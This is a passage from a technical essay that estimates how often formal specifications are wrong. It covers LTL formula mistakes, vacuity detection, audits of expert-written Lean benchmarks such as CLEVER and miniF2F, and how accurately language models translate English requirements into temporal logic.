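The written formula is a tautology, meaning that every possible run satisfies it, even that of a parked car. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the "if" part is false at that moment, so the implication is true. If the speed stays above 100 for all 30 seconds, it is also above 100 for the first 20, so the implication is true at the start.

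Precedence, the order in which operators apply, causes another kind of error. People learn at school that multiplication comes before addition, but few learn whether G comes before →.

- Meant: G (*alarm* → *stop*)
- Written: G *alarm* → *stop*

G applies to the shortest expression after it, which here is just *alarm*. The written formula therefore means that if the alarm sounds at every step, the robot is stopped at step 0. If the alarm is silent at even one step, the formula is true regardless of what the robot does.

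The order of quantifiers matters in a similar way. In a logic that can refer to individual objects, ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". Suppose each robot r needs a charger c, and different robots may use different chargers.

- Meant: ∀r ∃c *uses*(r, c)
- Written: ∃c ∀r *uses*(r, c)

The second line requires one charger that all the robots use. LTL has no quantifiers over objects, but G and F range over steps, and their order raises the same difficulty. G F *dock* ("always eventually") means that the robot keeps coming back to the dock, while F G *dock* ("eventually always") means that at some point it goes there and never leaves. The two English phrases are easy to mix up.

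Programmers bring a further assumption with them, which is that a variable keeps its value until some instruction changes it.

- Meant: once the robot has picked up the parcel, it carries it until delivery.
- Written: G (*pick* → X *carry*)

The formula requires the robot to be carrying the parcel one step after picking it up. It doesn't constrain any later step, so the robot may drop the parcel right after that. To rule that out, the engineer needs a second formula, such as G (*carry* ∧ ¬*deliver* → X *carry*). A logical description of change also has to state what doesn't change, which AI researchers call the frame problem.

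Two formulas can each be reasonable and still conflict.

- First rule: G (*alarm* → X *stop*)
- Second rule: G (*call* → X ¬*stop*)

If the alarm sounds just as someone calls the robot, the two rules require it to be both stopped and moving at the next step. In *Analysing Sanity of Requirements for Avionics Systems*, Barnat, Bauch and colleagues (2015) distinguish consistency from realizability. A set of requirements is consistent if some system could meet it, and realizable if some system could meet it whatever its surroundings do. The robot's two rules are consistent, because a run in which nobody calls satisfies both. They are unrealizable because the robot controls neither the alarm nor the caller, so it can't prevent the conflict.

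The last addition, vacuous truth, can affect a correct formula too.

- Rule: G (*low* → *dock*)
- Run: the battery never gets low.

The rule holds for this run, but it would also hold for a robot that had no information about the dock's location. A formula is vacuous when it holds for a trivial reason like this one.

### How trained readers reason about Z

People can also make mistakes when they read formulas to check them. The main experiments on this use Z, a specification language that combines logic with set theory. A Z specification describes an operation by relating the values of variables before the operation to their values afterwards.

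*Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications* (Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, 1998) reports on four studies with 120 people who had an average of 4.6 years' experience with Z. Nearly all of them had studied formal logic. The studies examined whether such people still make the reasoning errors that psychologists find in the general population.

In the study of "if p then q", 40 people chose what followed from such a rule and one further fact. Given p, they correctly concluded q in 98% of answers. Given "not q", they correctly concluded "not p" in 83%. Nothing follows from "not p" or from q, for which the paper reports 73% and 85% correct respectively. Those two labels are probably swapped, because the inference from q is the hardest in both the paper's discussion and its statistical model. On some versions, up to 45% of participants wrongly made that inference. Someone who reasons like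 this will look at G (*low* → *dock*), see the robot at its dock and conclude that the battery is low. They may then approve the formula, believing that it keeps a fully charged robot away from the dock.

Participants got 90% right when the rules were about things like a library or a nuclear reactor, and 79% when they were about colors and shapes. But in the other three studies, the abstract group did better on many tasks, so meaningful names don't always help.

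The wording of a formula can affect the error rate even when the meaning stays the same. One rule for a missile system stated that if the missile's position differs from the target, the report is a miss. An equivalent rule is that if the report is a hit, the position is the target. Vinter and colleagues fitted a model to their data, and it predicts that an expert given a report of a hit would fail to conclude that the missile is at the target 4.4% of the time with the first version and 0.5% with the second. These predictions are rough, because the model accounts for only 18% of the variation in people's answers. But if error rates can differ ninefold between two formulas with the same meaning, no single error rate for formulas will be very accurate.

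The team's reports on other parts of logic had mixed results. *A study of disjunctive and conjunctive reasoning in formal logic* (Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, 1997) found that few everyday habits carried over to "and" and "or", and that the formal notation helped. *Quantified reasoning in formal specification* (Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, 1997) reported that many everyday errors did carry over to "all" and "some". Temporal formulas rely heavily on the constructs that people handled badly, because G and F are in effect "all" and "some", and most reactive requirements contain an "if".

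Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, concluded that these worries were exaggerated. They tested 25 students in the last third of a course on Z. The students answered 89% of the questions about mathematical symbols correctly, 79% of those about implications and 63% of those about incomplete operations. They answered 83% correctly when there was a single implication, but only 66% when one implication contained another.

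The 79% matches the score of the earlier study's abstract group, so the two teams disagree mainly about how good the scores are. Getting one answer in five wrong is respectable for students two months into a subject but alarming for people who approve safety rules. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, add that the 89% measured little more than whether people could recognize symbols they were being taught at the time.

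The 63% figure comes from the assumption that variables keep their values. One question described an operation that adds an item, but its conditions didn't cover every case. Z leaves the outcome open in the remaining cases. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer think the students read the specification like a program, in which anything not mentioned stays as it was. They advise specification writers to state the result for every case.

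### Vacuity detection, step by step

Software can find some of these errors without knowing what the author wanted. Vacuity detection makes a small change to a formula and checks whether the system still satisfies it. *LASA* (2025) gives the standard definition: a system satisfies a formula vacuously if it satisfies the formula and some part of the formula has no effect on that result. The paper applies vacuity detection to security properties that a language model drafts for chips.

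Take the rule that a low battery must lead to a visit to the dock, G (*low* → F *dock*).

1. A model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a model of the system, confirms that the formula holds.
2. The tool selects a part of the formula, such as F *dock*, and replaces it with "true" or "false", whichever makes the whole formula harder to satisfy. Here that is "false", and the result is equivalent to G ¬*low*.
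3. The model checker runs again. If the new formula fails, F *dock* was doing some work, and the failing run is a useful example, because the battery gets low in it and the robot does go to the dock. If the new formula holds, the battery never gets low in the model and the original pass was vacuous.
4. The tool repeats this with the other parts. Replacing *low* with "true" gives G F *dock*. If that holds, the robot keeps going to the dock whatever the state of its battery, and the rule has no influence.

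One replacement is enough for a part that occurs only once. If it occurs several times, the problem can become much harder to compute.

The method misses some trivial passes. In the misspelled G ¬*stiars*, the tool replaces *stiars* with "true", which gives a formula that no run satisfies. The verdict changes, so the tool reports no problem. If the engineer had misspelled *low* in the battery rule, the tool would have reported a vacuous pass.

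Engineers can also apply the idea before they have a model. Barnat and colleagues, who tried their methods on avionics requirements with the manufacturer Honeywell, start from the formulas that would make a rule vacuous. For "every request is followed by a response", these are "no request ever happens" and "responses keep coming forever". They then add the opposites as requirements, so at least one run must contain a request, and in at least one run the responses must stop for good.

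*A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* describes a further approach, which is to examine the formula on its own. If replacing part of the formula gives an equivalent one, then every system that satisfies the original does so vacuously. A solver can test for equivalence by searching for a trace that satisfies one formula but not the other. Greenman and colleagues misjudged the meaning of G *red* U ¬*red*, which is vacuous in this sense. Replacing G *red* with "false" leaves ¬*red*, which is equivalent to the original, so a tool would have shown them that G *red* had no effect.

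The solver also needs information about how the propositions are related. Dokhanchi and colleagues give the example of one proposition for a speed above 100 and another for a speed above 80. A solver that treats them as independent will include traces in which a car goes faster than 100 but not faster than 80, and so may miss a vacuous formula. Their tool therefore splits the speeds into ranges that don't overlap.

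### How common vacuity and contradiction are

The best-known figure comes from Ilan Beer, Shoham Ben-David, Cindy Eisner and Yoav Rodeh, who developed vacuity detection for hardware at IBM in the 1990s. They wrote that typically about 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design, a rule of thumb based on their experience rather than a count from a defined sample.

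The 20% also isn't an error rate for formulas. A request might never occur because the formula names the wrong signal, but also because the model of the chip is faulty or an assumption about the surroundings is too strict, and the 20% includes all three cases. It leaves out wrong formulas that failed or that passed for a substantial reason.

Some vacuous passes are harmless. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers don't regard all the vacuities found in real projects as problems. For example, an engineer might keep a rule for an emergency that a particular design can't get into. In *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, Ben-David and Kupferman proposed sorting the results by importance because users find some highly informative and others meaningless. People also learn to ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms.

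More recent evidence comes from GR(1), a fragment of LTL in which a specification consists of assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the system must provide. Engineers use it to generate controllers automatically, which takes polynomial time for GR(1) but doubly exponential time in the length of the formula for LTL in general (*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, 2026). In *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Shalom (2020) checked benchmark specifications from the literature and found that vacuities were "indeed common". They used no model, so the vacuities came from the formulas themselves. But a redundant formula also counts as vacuous, so the finding doesn't show how many specifications were wrong.

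Rates for contradictions are harder to find. They depend on the number of formulas differently from rates for other errors, because any two formulas can conflict. Ten formulas form 45 pairs, and some conflicts appear only when three or more formulas apply together. Barnat and colleagues search for the smallest sets of formulas that conflict, so the engineer can see which requirements to reconsider. Their method saves time by skipping any set that contains a known conflict and any subset of a set known to be consistent.

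### What the checks catch

The table below applies these checks to mistakes from this section and the previous one. "Against a system" means that engineers have a model of a correctly behaving robot and investigate both failed checks and vacuous passes.

| Meant | Written | Formula alone | Against a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| G (*low* → *dock*) | G (*low* ∧ *dock*) | Missed | Caught: the check fails |
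| G (*low* → *dock*) | *low* → *dock* | Missed | Caught as vacuous if the battery starts full |
| G (*alarm* → *stop*) | G *alarm* → *stop* | Missed | Caught as vacuous if every run has a silent step |
| G F *dock* | F G *dock* | Missed | Caught: the check fails when the robot keeps leaving |
| Red light on exactly once | ¬*red* U (*red* ∧ G ¬*red*) | Caught: no run satisfies it | Caught |
| G ¬*stairs* | ¬*stairs* | Missed | Missed |
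| F (*shelf* ∧ X F *desk*) | F *shelf* ∧ F *desk* | Missed | Missed |
| The robot carries the parcel until delivery | G (*pick* → X *carry*) | Missed | Missed |

The three formulas that both checks miss are too weak, but every part of them still has an effect. A tool cannot distinguish them from formulas that were meant to be that weak, so only someone who knows the intent can identify the error.

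Small changes in the numbers can also determine whether a tool finds an error. If the vehicle in the survey had to stay above 100 for 40 seconds instead of 20, the respondent's formula would no longer be a tautology, because a car that exceeds 100 from the start and slows down after 35 seconds would violate it. Every part of the formula would also affect whether it holds, so it would pass every check on the formula alone. The parked car would still satisfy it, even though it never exceeds 100.

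Checking a formula against a system catches much more. When the formula is an "if … then" rule, this includes the most common LTL mistake, a missing G. But an engineer writing an objective for a learning agent doesn't have a finished system yet. Dokhanchi and colleagues offer a partial substitute that looks for vacuous passes in recorded runs. Its usefulness is limited by how varied those runs are, and a learning agent's runs are available only after at least some training.

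### The net effect on the error rate

The error rates for LTL already include most of what logic adds and removes, because Greenman and colleagues counted errors in finished formulas. Multiplying their 28% error rate by a further factor for abstraction would count the same difficulty twice. Comparison with spreadsheets still shows that logic clearly adds more errors than it removes, since it can remove less than half of the errors in a typical spreadsheet, yet LTL formulas are wrong at least five times as often.

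Automatic checks reduce the error rate, but probably not to the levels familiar from spreadsheets and code. To bring it from 28% down to 5%, they would have to catch 82% of the wrong formulas. Of the 15 mistakes by researchers that Gordon analyzed, 12 followed from features of English, and nearly all of those were omissions, which checks on the formula alone generally miss. If the checks missed all 12 and caught the other three, the rate would fall to about 22%. With a good model of the system, they might catch half of the errors, though that is a guess, and 14% of formulas would still be wrong.

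The LTL tests also couldn't reveal some of the errors that logic adds. Participants wrote one formula at a time, so their formulas couldn't contradict one another, and the colored lights gave them few reasons to think about what stays the same from one step to the next. Real specifications are prone to both contradictions and missing rules about what stays the same. Software can find the contradictions, but it can't detect that a rule about keeping hold of the parcel is missing, because a robot that drops the parcel hasn't broken any rule in the specification.

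## Specialist authors: audits of expert-written formal statements

Researchers got 28% of their formulas wrong on the LTL test, although one might expect fewer errors in temporal logic, a specialist's language, than in spreadsheets, which anyone can build. These researchers were unpaid volunteers working alone, whereas specialists who publish a specification usually spend longer on it and ask a colleague to read it. The largest audits of such published work cover statements written in Lean.

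Lean is a programming language that can also be used to write mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks that a proof establishes a statement, but it can't check that the statement means what its author intended.

A Lean statement has much in common with an LTL formula. It is short, it combines "and", "or" and "if … then" with quantifiers, and it has to get every case right, just as a formula with G has to get every step right. But it describes a theorem or the result of a program instead of a trace, and it refers to numbers, lists and sets, each with its own rules in Lean's library. People also usually try to prove it, which gives them a chance to notice if it is false.

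### Half of the specifications in CLEVER

In *CLEVER*, Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote Lean specifications by hand for 161 small programming tasks to test whether language models can write programs and prove them correct. They spent an average of 25 minutes writing each specification and another 15 reviewing each other's work. They criticized an earlier collection of specifications generated by a language model because a program that always returned 0 satisfied one of them. They wrote that their own specifications were complete and closed such loopholes.

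Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited CLEVER with AI agents. For each task, the audit went as follows:

1. An agent read the English description and wrote its own specification without seeing the human one.
2. It tried to prove that the two specifications were equivalent.
3. If they weren't, it had to decide whether one of them contradicted the description or both were reasonable readings, and back this up with an argument, typically a counterexample.

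Sosso and colleagues inspected the findings of their strongest system, which ran Claude Opus 4.6, and sent them to the benchmark's authors, who accepted every one. Of the 161 human-written specifications, 80 were wrong. Another 13 tasks had descriptions that allowed two readings, which the auditors didn't count as errors.

The verdicts don't depend on one model. Two other systems, running GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, flagged 77 of the 81 faulty entries between them (the 80, plus one with a faulty helper definition). GPT-5.4 also flagged eight entries that Claude had rated sound. Five of these were among the 13 entries with two readings, so the systems disagreed mostly about ambiguous tasks.

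One of the 80 errors is in a specification that Thakur and colleagues printed in their paper as an example of good style. The program has to answer yes if a list reads the same in both directions and its sum is within a limit. Write *yes* for the answer, *pal* for the first condition and *sum* for the second. The obvious specification is

*yes* ↔ (*pal* ∧ *sum*),

where ↔ means "exactly when". The authors rejected it because a model could copy it straight into its program. They used this instead:

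(*yes* → *pal*) ∧ (*yes* → *sum*) ∧ (¬*pal* → ¬*yes*) ∧ (¬*sum* → ¬*yes*).

The last two clauses are the contrapositives of the first two, since "if yes, then pal" and "if not pal, then not yes" mean the same thing. All four clauses rule out only a wrong yes, so a program that answers no to every list satisfies the specification. The authors had criticized this kind of loophole in the earlier collection.

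### More time and more review

One could object that 15 minutes is too short for a review. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, took far more care. They chose 50 papers published since 2020 in the *Annals*, a leading pure mathematics journal, and wrote the main theorem of each in Lean by hand. This took ten months, or about six days per statement, though they spent some of that time adding missing definitions to Lean's library. The team, which included mathematicians from several fields with experience of Lean, then reviewed every statement in depth for wrong edge cases, missing hypotheses and misreadings of the paper.

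The team asked AI models to audit the collection, called AnnalsChallenge, only after that. They ran Claude Fable 5, then GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, then Claude Fable 5 again, and invited the models to test special cases and look for easy disproofs. People checked the findings. The models found nothing of mathematical significance for 32 papers, but for 11 they found mistakes that the team had made.

In the remaining seven cases, the journal article itself omitted an assumption that the theorem needs. Most of these gaps are trivial. For instance, a theorem by W. T. Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao needs a certain set to be nonempty, but the paper leaves this unstated. The human reviewers had already caught slips in two other papers.

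The team's own error rate after review was therefore 22%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 36%. The rate for all papers in the journal would probably be higher, because the team started with the theorems that were easiest to state. Lean's library already had all the definitions needed for 36 of the 50.

*Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower figure for a public collection of research problems in Lean. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution. The project drew 100 statements at random from everything in the collection except open problems, and a later audit found at least 14 that didn't match their sources.

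That 14% covers more than expert-written problems. Of the 100 statements, 43 were tests or basic facts about definitions. Contributors add these as checks and have nearly always proved them. If none of the 43 was wrong, the rate among the other 57 was 25%. Contributors wrote the early entries by hand but most of the recent ones with AI tools, so the figure also mixes handwritten and AI-assisted statements.

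Public use is also a form of review, but it seems to be a weak one. Since 2021, researchers have scored theorem provers on miniF2F, a set of 488 problems mainly from mathematics competitions. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) compared every Lean statement with its source and corrected more than 300. About 40% of the formal statements contained an error.

Many statements in miniF2F were also easier than the original problems. One contest problem from 1990 requires finding the positive solution of an equation with three fractions. The Lean version added three unnecessary assumptions, that each of the denominators is nonzero. A problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad requires proving an inequality and finding when the two sides are equal, but the Lean version left out the second part.

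### What specialists get wrong

Of the 80 faulty specifications in CLEVER, 48 had what Sosso and colleagues call encoding pitfalls, meaning that the author used the notation in a way that didn't express the idea. The most common, in 15 specifications, was an "and" in place of an "if … then", the same confusion that turns the rule about the robot's battery into G (*low* ∧ *dock*). Another 12 had missing parentheses. In a task on swapping upper and lower case, this meant that a program could satisfy the specification by returning its input unchanged.

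In 21 specifications, the author described the wrong behavior. One specified decryption for a task about encrypting a text. Another specified the smallest prime number in a list instead of the largest, as described in the task. Most of the others left out a condition or a special case, such as an empty list.

Firsching and colleagues sorted 291 corrected statements from Formal Conjectures into six types:

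| Type of error | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | 9 | Misplaced parentheses |
| Semantic | 103 | Forgetting that Lean's natural numbers include 0 |
| Misrepresentation | 140 | Leaving out a condition that the source states |
| Implicit convention | 23 | The source means "for all large enough N" but leaves this unsaid |
| Reporting | 15 | A later paper has "equal to" where the original had "at most" |
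| Mathematical | 1 | The source omits a bound, which makes the problem trivial |

The first three types arise in translation and make up 87% of the cases. In the other 13%, the source is wrong or leaves something unstated, so even a faithful translation would be wrong.

A semantic error can be very hard to see. To define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as x² + x + 1, a contributor wrote the first of these lines, and the project later replaced it with the second:

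```
∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
∀ i ≤ f.natDegree, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

No polynomial satisfies the first line, although it sounds right. It requires the coefficient of xⁱ in f to be odd for every natural number i, but in Lean x² + x + 1 also has coefficients for x³, x⁴ and every higher power, and these are all 0, which is even. With this definition, any conjecture that begins "if all coefficients of f are odd" would be vacuously true. The second line covers only the coefficients up to the highest power that occurs in f.

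The two classifications don't match exactly. A wrong "and" is an encoding pitfall in CLEVER's list but would probably count as a misrepresentation in Formal Conjectures. In both collections, though, most errors arose in translating a usable source into a formula. That is surprising for authors who know the notation well, but it fits the LTL studies, where researchers who knew what G means still left it out.

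AnnalsChallenge has a larger share of errors that come from the source paper. The AI models found a problem in 18 statements, and seven of these problems (39%) were already in the paper. This may be because the team's review had already removed many translation errors, while gaps in a published theorem are harder to notice because experts fill them in without thinking.

### How errors come to light

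People usually try to prove Lean statements, but this reveals an error only if the error has made the statement impossible to prove. In miniF2F, 16 of the roughly 195 statements with errors were unprovable. A prover could presumably have proved most of the others without anyone noticing that they differed from the source.

CLEVER allows a more exact test, because the audit provides a list of known errors. In a separate stage, the agents wrote a program for each human specification and tried to prove that the program satisfied it. This stage exposed only about half of the 81 faulty entries: 44 with Claude, 41 with GPT-5.4 and 39 with Kimi. For 34 of the 81, Claude wrote a program and proved that it satisfied the faulty specification.

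Errors that weaken a specification are the hardest to find in this way. Sosso and colleagues picked out 17 entries with types of error that typically weaken a specification, such as a missing condition. Claude completed a proof for 13 of them, but for only 21 of the other 64. They call this comparison exploratory because they inferred from the type of error whether it weakened the specification, instead of checking each entry. But the result makes sense, because a weaker specification is easier to satisfy.

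Methods that take less effort found even fewer problems. In another team's study, property-based testing, which tries a specification on many generated inputs, flagged 18 of CLEVER's 161 entries. Even if all 18 were among the 80 errors, the testing detected no more than 23% of them. A third team used a similar tool to look for inputs on which a program violated its specification, and found such inputs for ten entries.

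Software can also search for suspicious patterns in the text of a statement. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) did this for five Lean benchmarks in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*. Lean gives every arithmetic operation a result, even where ordinary mathematics has none, so 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers and 2/0 is 0. Their checkers look for subtractions and divisions, try to prove that these cases can't occur, and issue a warning if the proof fails. Other checkers look for a counterexample to the whole statement or for assumptions that contradict each other.

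The checkers produced 4,833 findings on 10,318 statements. This 47% ratio is not an error rate, because one statement can set off several warnings and many warnings are harmless. The same problem can also count several times, because the 10,318 statements include 13 versions of the five benchmarks, seven of them versions of miniF2F.

In 398 cases, the software had a machine-checkable proof that something was wrong. Of these, 199 come from a single benchmark and concern axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. The other 199 amount to about 2% of the statements. This figure greatly understates the error rate because a checker of this kind cannot detect a mismatch with the original problem, such as a statement about the smallest prime when the problem is about the largest.

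Removing every error appears to be hard. Ospanov and colleagues released two corrected versions of miniF2F and said they had checked every statement by hand. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran their checkers on both and certified eight faults in each.

### Why a count of fixes is a lower bound

Browning and colleagues report that by 2 October 2026 Formal Conjectures contained 3,604 statements and its maintainers had merged 511 fixes. Firsching and colleagues instead give 7,559 statements and 291 fixed cases.

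These numbers are compatible. The 291 cases date from when the collection had 2,615 statements, and the maintainers have kept fixing errors since. The 7,559 is a later total that includes 2,752 tests and basic facts about definitions, which the project's website hides by default. The 3,604 probably excludes them. If so, the ratio of fixes to statements has hardly changed, from 15% (291 to 1,993) at the earlier date to 14% (511 to 3,604) in October.

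The share of statements that were wrong when submitted is at least about 14% and may be much higher, because that figure counts only errors that someone noticed and fixed. Many of the statements are open conjectures, so nobody has a proof that would test them. Some errors come to light only when an AI system finds a suspiciously easy solution, as with Erdős Problem 124.

The number of wrong statements is less certain because one statement can need several fixes. Firsching and colleagues list several corrections related to a single problem about graphs, so the 511 fixes may have affected fewer than 511 statements. An audit of a random sample counts each statement only once, but it still misses any errors the auditors overlook. Firsching and colleagues therefore describe their 14 in 100 as a lower bound.

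### Why the rates differ

| Statements | Length | Review before the audit | How auditors found errors | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER: 161 program specifications | A few lines, often with several clauses | 15 minutes by colleagues | Comparison with a second specification | 50% |
| The same 161 | The same | The same | Tests on generated inputs | 11% |
| AnnalsChallenge: 50 theorems | One theorem, with definitions from the library | In depth, by mathematicians who know Lean | AI comparison with the paper, then a human check | 22% |
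| Formal Conjectures: random sample of 100 | One theorem or test, usually a few lines | Mandatory, by people who know Lean and the field | Earlier fixes, manual checks and AI checks | At least 14% |
| miniF2F: 488 problems | One theorem, usually a few lines | Years of public use | Manual comparison with the source | About 40% |

The first two rows differ only in how people looked for errors. Anyone who had seen only the 11% would have considered CLEVER a fairly sound collection. Error rates in other collections may also be low because the search was weak, so the first thing to ask is how people searched.

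The tasks also differed. A program specification has to state the right result for every possible input, including empty lists and negative numbers, and many of CLEVER's errors concern such inputs. A mathematician can often rely on a library definition that others have already reviewed. CLEVER also made specifications harder to write by avoiding direct wording. For the task of adding two numbers, x and y, it required that the result minus x minus y be zero. The specification about lists shows that this indirectness could cause errors, since the version CLEVER rejected was correct. An engineer who writes a specification for a robot has no reason to hide its meaning, so CLEVER's 50% is probably too high for ordinary work.

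Even for similar tasks, some teams make far fewer errors than others. In an earlier experiment, Sosso and colleagues ran the same provers on CLEVER and on Verina, another Lean benchmark for verified programs. They found faults in 17 of 49 CLEVER entries (35%) and 6 of 189 Verina entries (3%). Both shares are rough, because the counts include some faulty programs as well as faulty specifications, and proof attempts miss many errors. But the method was the same for both, and the shares differ by a factor of ten. Powell and colleagues found a similar spread among spreadsheets.

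The last difference is what counts as an error. Of the 14 faulty statements in the sample from Formal Conjectures, seven differed slightly in meaning from the source but were still valid problems and at least as hard. Four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. Counting only the last two groups would give an error rate of 7% instead of 14%. A slight difference in meaning could matter a good deal for a robot, so the 14% figure seems the better guide.

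### What expertise and review buy

On the LTL test, knowledge of the subject reduced the error rate from 47% to 28%, a cut of two fifths. The effect of review is harder to measure, because none of the Lean audits compares specialists with beginners, or the same statements before and after review. If the statements in AnnalsChallenge had started at the LTL researchers' 28%, review would have removed only about a fifth of the errors. But the AnnalsChallenge theorems were much more complicated than the LTL test's sentences about colored lights, so their initial error rate was probably higher and review probably removed a larger share.

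The audits show that formal statements written by experts and reviewed by people have a far higher error rate than the 1% to 5% familiar from spreadsheet cells and lines of code. The lowest rate from a thorough audit is 14%, and that sample included many simple tests. The AnnalsChallenge team took about six days per statement and knew that other people would try to prove its theorems, though specialists might be even more careful with a safety rule than with a benchmark.

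A further check by AI models seems to have helped that team more. Since the corrected collection came out in August 2026, nobody has reported another error, and by 2 October AI systems had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 theorems. A proof shows that a formal statement is true, but the statement could still be weaker than the theorem in the paper.

Some of these errors can't occur in temporal logic. LTL has no subtraction that stops at zero and no default value for a missing list entry. In CLEVER, eight of the 80 wrong specifications had only faults of this kind, which come from Lean's rules about numbers, lists and types. Without those faults, 72 of the 161 specifications (45%) would still be wrong. Such faults make up a larger share of the errors in Formal Conjectures. If all the semantic errors disappeared, and if the sample of 100 had the same mix of types as the 291 fixed cases,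 the 14% error rate would fall to about 9%.

A Lean specification also tends to be longer than a single temporal formula. The one about lists has four clauses. If that were typical of CLEVER and each clause were independently wrong with the same probability e, then 1 − (1 − e)⁴ = 50%, so e would be about 16%. This conversion is rough, but the result is within the 10% to 30% range that seemed reasonable for an unchecked LTL formula.

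Other differences suggest that temporal logic is riskier than Lean. In a Lean theorem, a variable declared at the start automatically stands for every value of its type. LTL has no such default, so an author has to remember to write the G ("always") operator. Attempts to prove a Lean statement also expose at least some errors, whereas a specification for a learning agent gets no such test unless its author arranges one.

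An error rate of 10% to 20% seems plausible for a temporal formula that one specialist has written and another has reviewed. This estimate rests on indirect evidence, since nobody seems to have audited a large set of reviewed temporal specifications in this way. At those rates, a specification of ten formulas has a 65% to 89% chance of containing at least one error if errors are independent. The chance is lower if errors cluster. Clustering also limits how much a reviewer can help, because a colleague with the same training may well share the author's habits. A reviewer who would have left out the G is unlikely to notice that it is missing.

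## Specifications written by language models and checked by people

The error rates cited so far come mostly from people who wrote their own formulas. In 2026, a language model often drafts the formula from a person's English requirement, and the person decides whether to accept it. If a share d of the drafts are wrong and the reviewer catches a share r of those, then d × (1 − r) of the formulas stay wrong. For example, if a quarter of the drafts are wrong and the reviewer catches half of them, 12.5% of the formulas stay wrong. The error rate for people writing formulas, such as the 28% from the LTL test, measures neither d nor r. Most recent research measures d.

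### Translating English into temporal logic

A well-formed formula can easily have the wrong meaning. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 93.7% of a translation system's formulas were well formed, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the correct formula. The useful studies are therefore the ones that check meaning.

Even by that standard, models used to look almost perfect. English and Walker (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, found that existing systems had trouble only when they had to connect a formula to the states of a particular system. But their benchmark varies just 43 basic formulas. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, built a more varied test:

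1. Software generates random LTL formulas and discards any that are trivial, contradictory or equivalent to one it has already kept.
2. Fixed rules turn each formula into a stilted English sentence, and three language models paraphrase it. This gives 5,900 sentences for 1,475 formulas.
3. The model under test translates each sentence back into LTL, and a solver checks whether the result is equivalent to the original formula.

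Accuracy fell as the formulas became larger and more deeply nested, but the length of the English sentence mattered little. Some of the formulas nest temporal operators nine deep, which few engineers would do, so the scores probably understate accuracy on ordinary rules.

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* used 15 requirements from real software documents. Six models translated each one five times, and the researchers judged all 450 formulas by hand. About a quarter were wrong, and two of the 15 requirements accounted for roughly two fifths of those. One of the two permits a manual override except under two named conditions. Writing e and h for the conditions and p for the permission, a typical draft came down to this:

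G ((¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p)

The formula requires the system to permit the override when neither condition holds, but it doesn't forbid permitting it when one of them does, so a system that always permits the override satisfies the formula. Four of the six models got this requirement wrong in all five attempts, so asking them again would have helped little.

Models made different mistakes on other texts. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) tested GPT-4o on requirements for two aerospace systems. The model found 98.5% of the propositions but often combined them wrongly, such as by reading "unless" as "not" when it meant "until a condition occurs". *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) used signal temporal logic, which adds real-valued signals and explicit time intervals. ChatGPT's main mistake was attaching a condition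 to the wrong stretch of time.

| What the model translated | Model | Right in meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,900 sentences made from random formulas | Claude Opus 4.7 | 68–69% | Bayat and colleagues |
| The same sentences | GPT-5.5 | 63–67% | Bayat and colleagues |
| Instructions for a robot on a map of colored regions | Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% | Bayat and colleagues |
| 15 software requirements | GPT-5.2, the best of six | 83% | *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* |
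| The same requirements | GPT-5 mini, the weakest of six | 63% | *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* |
| 112 aerospace requirements | GPT-4o | 44% | *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* |
| Five ambiguous sentences | ChatGPT | 11 of 14 formulas | *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* |

The drop to 48% on the robot task fits what English and Walker found. *GinSign* (2025) reports the same problem for an older system, which chose the right operators in 95% to 99% of cases but got both the operators and the propositions right in only 46% to 60%. A reviewer therefore has to check whether the G is there and also what *stairs* refers to.

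On the software requirements, the models got 17% to 37% of their first drafts wrong, a range that includes the 28% error rate for human researchers. The tests are too different to compare the models with the researchers, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes.

### Drafts that have passed tests

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report a much lower rate in *AUXSPEC*. They had the model Kimi K3 draft Lean specifications for 3,037 problems from the programming site LeetCode. Each specification has a precondition, which describes the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which describes the correct outputs. The postcondition also has a second version that can run on test cases. The pipeline accepted a draft only if it compiled, gave the right verdict on every test and passed review by other models. Only 35% of the problems passed every stage at the first attempt, and Kimi K3 repaired the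 rest in up to 18 rounds.

One of the authors then compared 300 of the problems with their descriptions, without any help from AI. This review and a later attempt to prove the programs correct confirmed errors in 22 problems, or 7.3%. Some of these errors were in the program and not in its specification:

| Difficulty | Problems | Problems with any error | Faulty preconditions or postconditions | Faulty programs |
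|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72 | 7 (9.7%) | 6 | 1 |
| Medium | 155 | 11 (7.1%) | 6 | 6 |
| Hard | 73 | 4 (5.5%) | 1 | 3 |
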